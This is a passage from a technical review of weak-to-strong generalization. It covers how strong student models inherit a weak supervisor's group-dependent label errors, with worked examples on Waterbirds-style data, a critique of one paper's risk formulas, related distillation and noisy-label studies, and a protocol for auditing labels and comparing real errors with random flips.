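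### Measuring how many mistakes a student copies

Agreement between student and supervisor gives a quick indication. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. Any agreement beyond that must come from shared mistakes, so

share of examples both get wrong ≥ agreement − supervisor's accuracy

This check needs only an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy. With labeller B and the student that has both features, agreement is 96.6% and B's accuracy is 94.6%, so the two must share mistakes on at least 2.0% of the pictures. The actual figure is 3.5%, higher than this bound because the student also overturned 150 correct labels, which reduced agreement. The student may therefore have copied mistakes even when agreement equals the supervisor's accuracy.

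In Burns and colleagues' plain fine-tuning experiments, the student's agreement with its supervisor was high for all tasks and model sizes, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. So real students copied some mistakes even without help from the prompt.

A more direct measure is how often the student repeats the supervisor's wrong answers on held-out examples with true labels. The student with both features repeats 350 of labeller B's 540 errors, or 65%, and none of labeller A's. The examples must be held out because a student can memorise a wrong training label without learning any pattern. It also helps to run the same count on a student trained on true labels, which may get some of these examples wrong even without learning from the supervisor. At a supervisor error rate of 5.4%, a random sample of 1,000 examples with true labels would include about 54 that the supervisor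 gets wrong.

Training a linear classifier on the student's frozen features is a quick first version of this check. Burns and colleagues found that such classifiers showed broadly the same trends as full fine-tuning and took far less time.

How well the student's features predict the weak labels doesn't by itself show whether the student can reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, because correct labels are predictable too. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a training method, devised by AI agents at Anthropic, that scores each example partly on this predictability and on whether similar examples have the same weak label. The method keeps the top-scoring half and reached a PGR of 0.75 on a data set of chat preferences. On labeller B's minority group, those two criteria would give the wrong labels higher scores than the correct ones, since 70% of the neighbours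 share the wrong label.

### Do more capable students copy more mistakes?

In the linear setting, extra features can only lower a student's floor and raise the error it inherits. The background-only student has a floor of 0.190 and inherits 0.001 of B's error, while the student with both features has a floor of 0 and inherits 0.100. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether a more capable student does better or worse overall.

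Burns and colleagues worried that students would inherit their supervisors' errors. They conjecture that, of two students equally good at the real task, the one better at imitating its supervisor will generalise less well. They also expect future models to have clear internal representations of human behaviour, which would make human mistakes easy to imitate. Their students may have had no such representation of a small model's mistakes, so the results could be too optimistic.

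Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did on language tasks, even though they had more capacity and were trained to imitate the same labels without early stopping. PGR also rose with student size on these tasks, often exceeding 50% for the largest students, but it fell with student size on chess puzzles. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with relatively little data.

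The amount of data probably matters most. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then dropped before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked, which requires true labels, raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. These students began to learn the supervisors' errors well before they could memorise individual examples.

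Later work with much more data supports the worry. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained language models on the outputs of other models, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (pieces of text). Students larger than their supervisors outperformed them only when data was limited. With enough tokens, the student's loss rose again until it matched the supervisor's. The paper attributes this to a larger student's ability to represent whatever function the supervisor computes, which it will learn if given the supervisor's outputs on enough inputs. This is the strongest evidence that a capable student eventually imitates its supervisor, although it concerns average loss in next-word prediction and not individual mistakes on a labelled task.

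*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds a similar optimum in a simpler theoretical model, where the student has exactly its supervisor's capacity and no penalty on its weights. The student can outperform the supervisor only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because that number determines whether the student retains more of the supervisor's signal or more of its noise. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Oh and colleagues on image networks, where stopping training early improved the student when data were abundant.

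A student can avoid copying its supervisor's errors if its training suits those errors. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that, in one family of regression models, a student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data grow, even when the supervisor's error never shrinks to zero. This requires the right penalty and model size, which may take true labels to find for a real student. The theorem also doesn't cover groups with misleading labels.

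A November 2025 LessWrong post argues, without experiments, that a student could learn to imitate its supervisor's mistakes. It compares these mistakes to typing errors in a textbook, which a student ignores because it considers only grammatical sentences. But a student with a wide enough range of hypotheses would eventually include one that predicts the errors. The post adds that the student may need to be much stronger than the supervisor, just as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to emulate it faithfully. It also notes that imitation would be easier if the pretraining data contained the supervisor's own output.

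Similarity between the two models may matter as much as the student's size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks, and measured how similar each pair's answers were before training. Students gained more in pairs whose answers differed more. The paper also finds that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, future supervisors and students could share more mistakes from the outset, and the student would have less knowledge of its own for correcting the labels. *SIMIT* (2026), which has vision-language models generate their own training signal, similarly finds that errors that fall on a model's existing failures reinforce them, while the same number of input-independent errors can leave the best solution unchanged. Liu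 and colleagues also include the overlap between the two models' features in their theory of group imbalance.

Results with newer models are less encouraging than the language-task results of 2023, but the two are hard to compare. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base on chat preferences, mathematics and code. Most of their hand-tuned baselines, which included plain training on the weak labels, reached a PGR of only about 0.2. They designed the data sets to be difficult and to contain few shortcuts, and they didn't report how many of the supervisor's mistakes the students copied. The low scores could therefore come from the students copying those mistakes or from tasks that were hard to learn from weak labels.

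## Strong students trained by a supervisor with group-dependent errors

When a supervisor is trained on data with few minority examples, its errors tend to concentrate on the minority group. In a paper accepted at ICLR 2026, Liu and colleagues studied strong students trained by such supervisors. They derived formulas for the errors of the supervisor and the student, then ran image experiments that varied the minority share of each model's training data. The experiments deserve more weight than the formulas, which cover only one source of group-dependent error and contain a doubtful step.

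### A model with core and group features

The theory is about regression, with a true answer that is a linear function of d_z core features. The supervisor learns from labels that equal the true answer plus random noise with variance σ_y². A separate *group feature* indicates which group an example belongs to. Its mean is 0 in the majority group and μ in the minority group, and its variance within each group is σ_ξ² in each direction. The ratio ‖μ‖²/σ_ξ² measures how clearly the groups are separated.

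Liu and colleagues give the example of cows, usually photographed in pastures, and camels, usually photographed in deserts. The core features describe the animal, and the group feature records whether the background is typical for it. Multiplying the two gives the background, since a cow on a typical background is in a pasture and a cow on an atypical one is in a desert. The same was true in the Waterbirds calculation, where the background b equalled the bird c in the majority group and −c in the minority group.

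The supervisor and the student both have the core features, so both can represent the true answer exactly. Both also have products of the core features with group features, so both can use the background. For each core feature, the supervisor learns p_T coefficients, one for the feature itself and p_T − 1 for its products with group features. The student learns p_S coefficients for each core feature. Liu and colleagues assume that a stronger model represents the groups more simply, so p_S is at most p_T. A matrix Ξ describes the overlap between the two models' group features. Its squared norm ‖Ξ‖² is 0 if the two sets of group features are unrelated and is at most p_S − 1.

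The supervisor fits n labelled examples with minority share η_ℓ by least squares. It then labels N new examples with minority share η_u, and the student fits those labels by least squares. The test data have minority share η_t.

### The two risk formulas

Let γ_z = d_z/n be the number of core features per labelled example. As the data sets and the number of core features grow together, the excess risks approach

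supervisor's risk = σ_y²γ_z · [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² · ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ²]

student's risk = σ_y²γ_z · [1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖²/σ_ξ²] + remainder

Here μ_T and μ_S are the differences between the groups in the supervisor's and the student's group features, respectively. The remainder is proportional to d_z/N, so it is negligible when unlabelled data are plentiful.

The first term in each bracket comes from label noise alone. The supervisor estimates p_T coefficients per core feature from noisy labels, and each estimate adds error. The student inherits only the part of this error that its features can express, which is 1 + ‖Ξ‖². This is the same filtering as in the projection argument, and it means the term is never larger for the student than for the supervisor.

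The second term comes from the spurious correlation. The supervisor is most accurate for the mix of groups in its own training data, and its risk grows with the squared distance from that mix, just as a line fitted to noisy points is less accurate further from their middle. A student that can't detect the supervisor's group features replaces them with their average over the unlabelled data, so it reproduces the supervisor's error at η_u, which is smallest when η_u equals η_ℓ.

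### A worked example

Suppose p_T = 3, ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² = 40 and η_ℓ = 0.4. Suppose also that the two models' group features are unrelated and unlabelled data are plentiful. In units of σ_y²γ_z, the supervisor's score on a balanced test set is 3 + 0.1² × 40 = 3.4. The student's score on any test set is 1 + (η_u − 0.4)² × 40.

| | Balanced test (η_t = 0.5) | Majority test (η_t = 0) | Minority test (η_t = 1) |
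|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 3.4 | 9.4 | 17.4 |
| Student, η_u = 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Student, η_u = 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Student with the supervisor's group features, any η_u | 3.4 | 9.4 | 17.4 |

With matching minority shares, the student has less than a third of the supervisor's risk on balanced tests. With η_u = 0.1, the student's risk is higher than the supervisor's, and no amount of unlabelled data fixes this. Liu and colleagues use these minority shares in their own example of failure, and show that the student fails on balanced tests whenever ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² exceeds 12.5(p_T − 1), which is 25 here. On minority tests, this student still does much better than its supervisor.

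The student with unrelated group features has the same risk on both groups. Liu and colleagues point out that this meets a standard definition of fairness, equal risk for every group. But by that definition, a student with a score of 4.6 on both groups is as fair as one with a score of 1.0 on both, though much less accurate.

In the last row, both models have identical group features. Then Ξμ_S = μ_T, the two parts of the spurious-correlation term add up to (η_t − η_ℓ)μ_T, and ‖Ξ‖² is 2, so the student's formula becomes the supervisor's. The student can express everything the supervisor learned, so it copies all of it, including the errors. Between these extremes, the gain generally shrinks as the overlap grows, consistent with the results of *Great Models Think Alike*.

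### An inconsistency in the balanced score

If the balanced test set draws half its examples from each of two separate groups, the supervisor's score on it should be the average of 9.4 and 17.4, which is 13.4. The table lists 3.4, so on that assumption at least one of the three scores is wrong.

The cause is a term in Liu and colleagues' proof. Under their definitions, a share η of the examples have a group feature centred at μ, so the average square of the group feature should contain η‖μ‖², but the proof has η²‖μ‖². That would be correct if the group features of all the examples had a single centre at ημ, partway between the groups. They report that simulations with 2,048 core features agree with the formulas, so the simulated data presumably had a single centre too.

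Repeating the example with two separate groups throughout, and a student whose own group features do not distinguish them, gives much smaller differences:

| | Balanced test | Majority test | Minority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Student, η_u = 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Student, η_u = 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The mismatch between η_u and η_ℓ still reduces the student's performance, and the reduction still grows with the square of the mismatch. But the reduction is now 0.3 instead of 3.6, and the student outperforms its supervisor on every test. In this corrected example, the student would outperform it on balanced tests at any η_u up to one half.

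The student can still do worse than its supervisor on the majority group. If η_ℓ is 5% and η_u is 50%, the supervisor scores 2.4 on majority examples and the student scores 3.8. A student with the same group features as its supervisor also still copies it exactly. The theory is therefore a reason to expect smaller gains when the minority shares differ, but it is weak evidence that the student will do worse than its supervisor on a balanced test.

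### Too little data or a fixed wrong rule

A more basic limit is that the theory describes only a supervisor that could learn the right rule but has seen too few examples to do so. Both formulas are multiples of σ_y²γ_z, so every error scales with label noise. Doubling the supervisor's labelled data halves its risk, and with noiseless labels both models would be perfect. Liu and colleagues prove that with unlimited labelled data the supervisor learns the true answer exactly, whatever the minority share.

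Labeller B is a different kind of supervisor, because nothing in the example suggests that more data would stop it from relying on the background. A keyword rule or a person with a settled misconception is similar. For these supervisors, the earlier arguments about which rule the labels favour and which errors the student can express are the relevant ones.

If the supervisor is a model, one can sometimes find out which kind it is by training it on several amounts of labelled data and checking whether its error rate on the minority group keeps falling. If the rate levels off well above zero, the formulas don't account for the remaining error. Real networks probably have both kinds of error, since they often rely on the background even when trained on correct labels.

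### Experiments on four image data sets

The experiments do not depend on the formulas. Liu and colleagues used five pretrained image models: ResNet-18, a CLIP model, ConvNeXt-L, DINOv2 and MAE. They froze each network and trained only a classifier on top of its features. In each of the ten possible pairs, the more accurate model was the student. All test sets were balanced.

Besides Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used three data sets. BFFHQ consists of face photographs, and the task is to tell young people from old ones, with gender as the spurious feature. They made BG-COCO themselves, combining cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones. ImageNet-9 has nine classes of object. Its backgrounds come from the object's own class in the unbalanced version and are random in the balanced one.

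In the first comparison, the supervisor learned from balanced data (η_ℓ = 0.5), and the minority share of the unlabelled data (η_u) rose from 0 to the highest value the data allowed (between 0.23 and 0.5). In the second, the supervisor learned from data with the original, very low minority share, and η_u rose from that share to 0.5. The table gives the number of pairs, out of ten, whose weak-to-strong gain changed in the direction the theory predicts.

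| Data set | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose, average accuracy | Balanced supervisor: gain rose, worst-group accuracy | Unbalanced supervisor: gain fell, average accuracy | Unbalanced supervisor: gain fell, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 | – | 9 | – |
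| **Total** | | **36 of 40** | **29 of 30** | **32 of 40** | **22 of 30** |

ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group. The same five models appear in all of the totals, so the pairs are far from independent and the effective samples are smaller than the totals.

For balanced supervisors, raising η_u brought the unlabelled data closer to both the supervisor's training data and the balanced test set, so almost any theory would predict the improvement. The results for unbalanced supervisors are more informative, because raising η_u then made the unlabelled data more like the test set but less like the supervisor's training data. Most of these students got worse. The supervisor did not change with η_u, so a lower gain means that the student's own accuracy fell.

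Collecting more minority examples to improve a student can instead make it worse if the supervisor is unreliable on those examples. True labels for the same examples would presumably help.

The earlier count of matched labels suggests another explanation for this result. If half of labeller B's 10,000 pictures were minority examples, instead of 5%, the background rule would match 8,400 of its labels and the bird rule 6,400, so the background rule's lead would grow from 200 labels to 2,000. With a labeller that mislabels only 40% of the minority group, the same change would raise the bird rule's lead from 100 to 1,000. If this explanation is right, the effect of adding minority examples depends on whether the supervisor mislabels more than half of them, which might account for some of the pairs whose gain rose. Comparing each supervisor's flip rate on the minority group with whether the gain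 rose or fell would help to separate the two explanations.

Group-dependent errors did not make the students fail in general. When both data sets had the original minority share, the gain averaged over pairs was positive on all four data sets. Those students had better features than their supervisors, and on balanced test sets they were more accurate despite the biased labels. (Liu and colleagues also propose retraining the student on the examples about which it is most confident, which is a correction and not a test of the theory.)

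All of this concerns frozen image features. A student that initially overlaps little with its supervisor could come to overlap more during full fine-tuning.

### Distillation and small groups

Researchers studying *knowledge distillation* noticed uneven effects on groups before anyone studied weak-to-strong generalization. In distillation, a student trains on a teacher model's class probabilities, usually mixed with the true labels. The teacher is normally at least as large as the student, so the results are only indirect evidence about weak supervisors.

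Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, trained image networks of different depths on ImageNet. The table shows how distillation changed the student's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on true labels alone. The worst ten classes are those with the lowest accuracy.

| Student | Teacher | Change on worst ten classes | Change over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
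| 18 layers | 18 layers | −3.80 | −0.13 |
| 18 layers | 34 layers | −3.60 | +0.15 |
| 18 layers | 50 layers | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 34 layers | 34 layers | −2.60 | +0.42 |
| 34 layers | 50 layers | −2.05 | +0.39 |
| 50 layers | 50 layers | −0.43 | +0.39 |

Accuracy on the worst classes fell for every pair, including the four whose average accuracy improved. On Adult, a data set for predicting whether a person's income reaches $50,000, distillation also raised average accuracy by 3.10 points but lowered accuracy by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women. Those models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the effect is not limited to neural networks.

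To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues studied a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have very few examples. They sorted the classes into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the sets, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the true one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. A student that takes a vote among the labels of nearby examples would behave this way.

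Distillation doesn't always lower accuracy on a small group. Lukasik and colleagues made a similar version of CIFAR-10, whose largest class had 100 times as many examples as its smallest, and distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.40 points. It also improved both average and worst-class accuracy on the ordinary versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that rarity alone doesn't predict harm, since a model can learn some classes from only a few examples. How often the teacher is confidently wrong about the group matters more.

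The amplification also depends on the training objective. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) reports that students had better worst-class accuracy than their teachers when the objective gave more weight to the worst classes.

The ImageNet and Adult results compare a student with one trained on true labels, whereas the weak-to-strong gain compares a student with its supervisor. A student can therefore be less accurate on a group than one trained on true labels and still be more accurate than its supervisor. Only the comparison within the ten sets of classes shows students doing worse than their teachers. The result is still worrying for weak supervision, because the student usually has no true labels to limit the damage.

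### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

A difference between η_ℓ and η_u is one kind of *distribution shift*, meaning a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied other kinds in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They compare the situation to that of a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine.

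In the first experiment, the supervisor trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and then labelled pictures from ImageNet-C, which contains the same kinds of picture with artificial corruptions. The student trained on these labels and was also tested on corrupted pictures. It was less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 types of corruption. When all the pictures were uncorrupted, the student outperformed the supervisor.

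A strong student can do worse than its supervisor on real data, and not only on the minority group, but the experiment does not show that group-dependent errors caused this. A corruption affects every picture, and it may raise the supervisor's error rate on all of them or make it assign many of them to the same few wrong classes. Random errors would mostly average out with enough data, so the failures suggest that the supervisor's errors had some pattern. But the student may also have had too few pictures to train on, or may itself have been less accurate on corrupted ones.

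Jeon and colleagues also trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their random starting point. The supervisors' accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so a supervisor's good score on familiar data is only weak evidence that it will label other data accurately.

Their method, RAVEN, takes advantage of this variation by combining several supervisors:

1. The student first trains only on examples to which all the supervisors give the same label, with equal weight for each supervisor.
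2. It then trains on all the examples, and the training adjusts the supervisors' weights together with the student's classifier.

In most cases the student ended up giving the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, without being told which one that was. Jeon and colleagues report that their method improved on the best alternative by 55% for images, 57% for text and 33% for preferences between chatbot answers. The text tasks included product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers and US medical exam questions labelled by a supervisor trained on Indian ones. In one preference task, supervisors trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness.

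RAVEN is less promising when all the supervisors rely on the same spurious feature. If they all learned from pictures in which 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, they may all label the same landbirds on water as waterbirds. The first step would then count those labels as reliable because the supervisors agree, and no choice of weights in the second step could recover the correct labels. Training the supervisors on different data would be a better safeguard than giving them different random starting points.

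### Fairness constraints on language models

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a strong language model becomes fairer if its weak supervisor has been trained to be fair. They used Pythia models of different sizes and, like Lukasik and colleagues, the Adult income data. They measured fairness by *demographic parity*, which requires a model to give positive predictions to the same share of each protected group. To encourage it, they penalized any correlation between a person's protected attribute and the model's output.

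Pawelczyk and colleagues compared training with no fairness penalty, with a penalty for the supervisor only, and with a penalty for both models. Without a penalty, little fairness carried over from the supervisor to the student. Fairness improved most clearly when both models had the penalty, so the student's training may need a constraint as well as the supervisor's. The researchers found the same pattern for robustness to altered or unfamiliar text, but not for privacy.

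These results provide little evidence about whether students correct group-dependent errors, because demographic parity doesn't depend on the true labels. Labeller B, for example, labels 4,750 of the 9,500 majority pictures and 250 of the 500 minority pictures as waterbirds. That is half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly, although it mislabels 2% of the majority pictures and 70% of the minority pictures. Someone checking a set of weak labels needs the error rate in each group, which a fairness score based on predictions alone can't provide.

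## Testing the difference with label sets of equal accuracy

The checks so far predict a student's behaviour from counts of labels and features. A more direct test is to train the same student on several label sets that contain the same number of wrong labels, but on different examples. If the student does much worse with the supervisor's real labels than with random flips, the number of errors can't explain the difference.

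### Auditing the supervisor's labels

The first step is an audit. Someone reliable gives true labels to a random sample of the examples that the supervisor has labelled, and counts the supervisor's errors in each group. With n audited examples from a group and a measured rate r, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n). An accuracy of 70% and a flip rate of 70% have the same margin:

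| Minority examples audited | Margin, in points | Random audits needed at a 5% minority share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 | 1,000 |
| 100 | ±9.0 | 2,000 |
| 200 | ±6.4 | 4,000 |
| 450 | ±4.2 | 9,000 |

Labeller B's flip rate of 70% is easy to distinguish from 50%, but a rate of 60% would take about 93 minority examples to distinguish, and a rate of 55% about 381. Only 0.5% of the examples in BFFHQ, the set of face photographs, are minority examples, so finding even 50 would take about 10,000 random audits.

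Auditing only the 340 pictures where Labeller B's label contradicts the background would wrongly put B's minority flip rate at 0%. The audit would find minority examples quickly, since 150 of the 340 pictures belong to the minority group, but a minority picture whose label contradicts its background is correctly labelled. B's 350 minority errors are all among the 9,660 pictures where label and background agree.

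An audit that takes equal numbers from both groups also needs reweighting before it gives an overall error rate. For labeller B, the unweighted figure would be 36% instead of 5.4%.

The auditor's labels can be wrong too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* documents mistakes in the test labels of ten data sets, although researchers normally treat such labels as the truth. If 2% of the auditor's labels were wrong at random, B's majority flip rate would appear to be 3.9% instead of 2%, while its minority flip rate would hardly change (69.2% instead of 70%). The auditor therefore has to be most careful when measuring low error rates.

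### Building the label sets

Random flips have to start from correct labels, so the test needs a pool of examples that all have true labels. Someone with true labels for the whole data set wouldn't need a weak supervisor, so in practice the pool is a subset, or a public data set with a similar structure. The supervisor must not have trained on the pool, because a model that has fitted its training examples makes far fewer mistakes on them than on new ones.

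Suppose the pool is the 10,000 pictures from the earlier example and the supervisor is labeller B. Each label set below has 540 wrong labels and is 94.6% accurate. The last column gives the prediction for a student that distinguishes all four combinations of bird and background and takes a majority vote within each.

| Label set | Wrong labels, majority (9,500) | Wrong labels, minority (500) | Student's minority accuracy |
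|---|---|---|---|
| Real weak labels | 190 | 350 | 0% |
| Symmetric flips | 513 | 27 | 100% |
| Class-conditional flips | 513 | 27 | 100% |
| Minority-only flips, as far as possible | 40 | 500 | 0% |
| Group-matched flips | 190 | 350 | 0% |

Class-conditional flips match the supervisor's error rate for each true class. They are a useful comparison for a supervisor that favours one class, but they add no information for labeller B. Minority-only flips are an extreme case. There are 540 errors but only 500 minority pictures, so all 500 are flipped and the other 40 errors go to the majority group.

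Group-matched flips are worth adding because they match the supervisor's error rate in each group but are random within it. If the student does equally badly with the real labels and the group-matched flips, the group error rates explain the damage. If it does worse with the real labels, the supervisor's mistakes probably also follow a pattern within the groups, such as more errors on small birds.

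Two details can make the comparison unfair. Flipping each label independently with a fixed probability gives 540 errors only on average, with a standard deviation of about 23, so it is better to draw exactly 540 examples at random and flip their labels. Also, weak models often give probabilities, as Burns and colleagues' supervisors did on language tasks. Probabilities carry information that flipped labels lack, so the fair comparison uses only the supervisor's most likely answer.

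### Training and scoring the student

1. Train the student on each label set from the same starting weights, with the same settings and number of steps. Repeat this with several random seeds, drawing new flips each time.
2. Train it on the true labels as well. This gives the ceiling for PGR and a baseline for the count of repeated mistakes.
3. Repeat the whole comparison with several amounts of data, keeping the minority share fixed. Liu and colleagues found that changing this share alone changes how much a student gains.
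4. Score every student on held-out examples that have both a true label and a label from the supervisor. Record its accuracy in each group and how often it repeats the supervisor's wrong labels.

The scores by group should be accuracies, not weak-to-strong gains. A student that gets 60% of the minority group right shows a gain of 30 points over labeller B's real labels but a loss of almost 35 points against symmetric flips, which are 94.6% accurate in that group.

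A count of repeated mistakes on training examples would depend mostly on when training stopped. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found that a network's fit to the wrong training labels first got worse and then improved until it was perfect.

The student will repeat some of the supervisor's mistakes by coincidence, so the count should also be compared with the student's error rate on examples the supervisor labelled correctly. In the voting example, the student repeats 65% of labeller B's mistakes but errs on only 1.6% of the examples that B labelled correctly, so it has clearly learned something about where B fails. Within the minority group, both rates are 100%, so the student has learned only that B fails on this group, not which examples in it B gets wrong.

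With symmetric flips, the student's error rate should fall towards that of a student trained on true labels as the data grow. With real weak labels, the error rate should level off at a higher value if the student can reproduce some of the labels' mistakes.

Errors on the minority group may even increase as the training set grows. The ridge-regression student from the earlier calculation got every minority picture right after training on 1,000 of labeller B's labels, and none right after 10,000. A test with 1,000 pictures would have found no difference between labellers A and B. If the pool is much smaller than the planned training set and the minority error rate is still rising at the largest size tested, the rate could be higher at the planned size, even if it is low in the test.

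### OpenAI's six label sets

Burns and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on language tasks in 2023. For each data set they took the weak model's labels and made five synthetic sets with the same error rate, by flipping true labels:

| Label set | Examples with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those that the weak model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompt | The longest, counted in characters |
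| Shortest prompt | The shortest |
| Strong model unconfident | Those on which the strong model, trained on true labels, is least sure |
| Strong model confidently correct | Those that the same strong model gets right with most confidence |

They report that generalization can "vary wildly" between these sets. PGR depended heavily on the structure of the errors, and random flips were among the kinds of error from which students generalized well. The effect of remedies such as the confidence loss also depended on this structure. So the accuracy of a label set does not determine what a student will learn from it, at least on these tasks.

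On three data sets, they also recorded how often the student agreed with its training labels during training. When the labels came from the weak model, the student often outperformed that model at first and later learned its errors. When the labels were wrong on the longest prompts, the student learned the errors much faster. When labels were flipped at random, the student often kept improving throughout training without learning the wrong labels.

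The longest-prompt set resembles a minority group in which every label is wrong. A student has to solve the task and then reverse its answer for long prompts to reproduce those labels. It can reproduce most of labeller B's labels just by looking at the background, which should be even easier. But none of the five synthetic sets includes a spurious feature that points to the wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't measure that case directly.

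Burns and colleagues also warn that it is trivial to choose label errors that still let the student generalise well, such as random ones, but that these errors are very unlike the human mistakes they ultimately care about.

### Human mistakes on CIFAR-10

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared human errors with random ones in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, with three workers labelling each picture. For each resulting label set, they made a synthetic one with class-conditional flips, in which each class had the same chance of being mistaken for each other class as in the human labels. They trained the same image network, ResNet-34, on both. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one worker labelled each picture.

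| Label set | Wrong labels | Test accuracy, human labels | Test accuracy, class-conditional flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per picture | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label if any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per picture | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With correct labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 9% of the labels wrong, random flips within classes lowered accuracy by less than one point, while human mistakes lowered it by about five. The networks also became confident in wrong human labels more readily than in wrong synthetic ones, which suggests that they were learning a pattern in the human mistakes.

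The set with 40% errors on CIFAR-10 exaggerates how badly people label, because it uses a wrong label whenever an annotator gave one. On CIFAR-100 the difference was small, and five of the eleven training methods compared did better with human labels than with synthetic ones. ELR, a method that discourages memorising wrong labels, also did better with human labels on every version of CIFAR-10.

The result also depends on the student. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 features using the same 40% set, and it got 95.7% of the test pictures right, 18 points more than ResNet-34. One student's result is weak evidence about another's, so the test should use the student that will be trained.

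### Web labels that did less harm than random flips

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) got nearly the opposite result with pictures from Google image search. They compared wrong web labels with symmetric flips at ten matched error rates from 0% to 80%. The data sets were Mini-ImageNet, with 100 object classes, and Stanford Cars, with 196 car models. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training, averaged over the ten error rates.

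| Data set | Training | Symmetric flips | Web errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | Fine-tuning a pretrained network | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet | From scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Stanford Cars | Fine-tuning a pretrained network | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Stanford Cars | From scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |

These figures are peak accuracies, measured at the point in training when the network did best on correctly labelled validation pictures. Using the peak favours symmetric flips, because networks trained on them lost much more accuracy afterwards than networks trained on web errors. The advantage of web errors would be larger at the end of training.

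The two studies used different kinds of "real" error, which probably explains most of the disagreement. CIFAR-10N keeps the original pictures, but people mislabelled some of them as other classes in the dataset. Jiang and colleagues replaced correctly labelled pictures with mislabelled web pictures, many of which belonged to none of the dataset's classes. Such a picture teaches the student something false about inputs that never occur in the test. It may also look like the class it is labelled as, which Jiang and colleagues suggest is why web errors did less damage.

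However, web errors were harder to correct. At a 50% error rate on Mini-ImageNet, the paper's method improved peak accuracy by 16.3% with symmetric flips but by only 2.4% with web errors. A method that works well on random flips may therefore do little for real labels, which is another reason to include the real labels in the test.

### When the student also has true labels

Even a small number of true labels can change the comparison. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, trained a network on many weak labels for CIFAR-10, then used its features to train a second model on a smaller number n of true labels. The weak labels in one experiment came from a simulated labeller, a separate network trained to 90% accuracy, and those in the other were true labels with 10% swapped at random.

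They measured how fast the error fell as n grew, writing the error as proportional to n^(−γ). A larger γ means faster learning.

| Weak labels | γ with true labels only | γ with weak labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated labeller | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Random swaps | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Doubling the number of true labels cuts the error by about 27% at γ = 0.46. The cut is 49% at γ = 0.97 and 43% at γ = 0.81, although the number of weak labels also grew with the square of n. The labeller with systematic errors helped at least as much as random swaps did, even though the random labels were slightly more accurate. Their accuracy was about 91% because a swap could return the original label.

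A likely reason is that the true labels determined the final predictor, while the weak labels only shaped its features. A network trained on labeller B's labels might similarly learn to represent both bird and background, and a few true labels on minority pictures could then train it to use the right one. But Robinson and colleagues didn't measure accuracy by group, so their result doesn't show that this would work. It also gives no reassurance to someone who will train on weak labels alone.

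### Results that mislead

On test pictures with the same mix as the pool, the voting student's average accuracy is only five points lower with labeller B's labels than with symmetric flips, a difference that could be mistaken for ordinary variation between label sets. On a balanced test set, the difference is 50 points.

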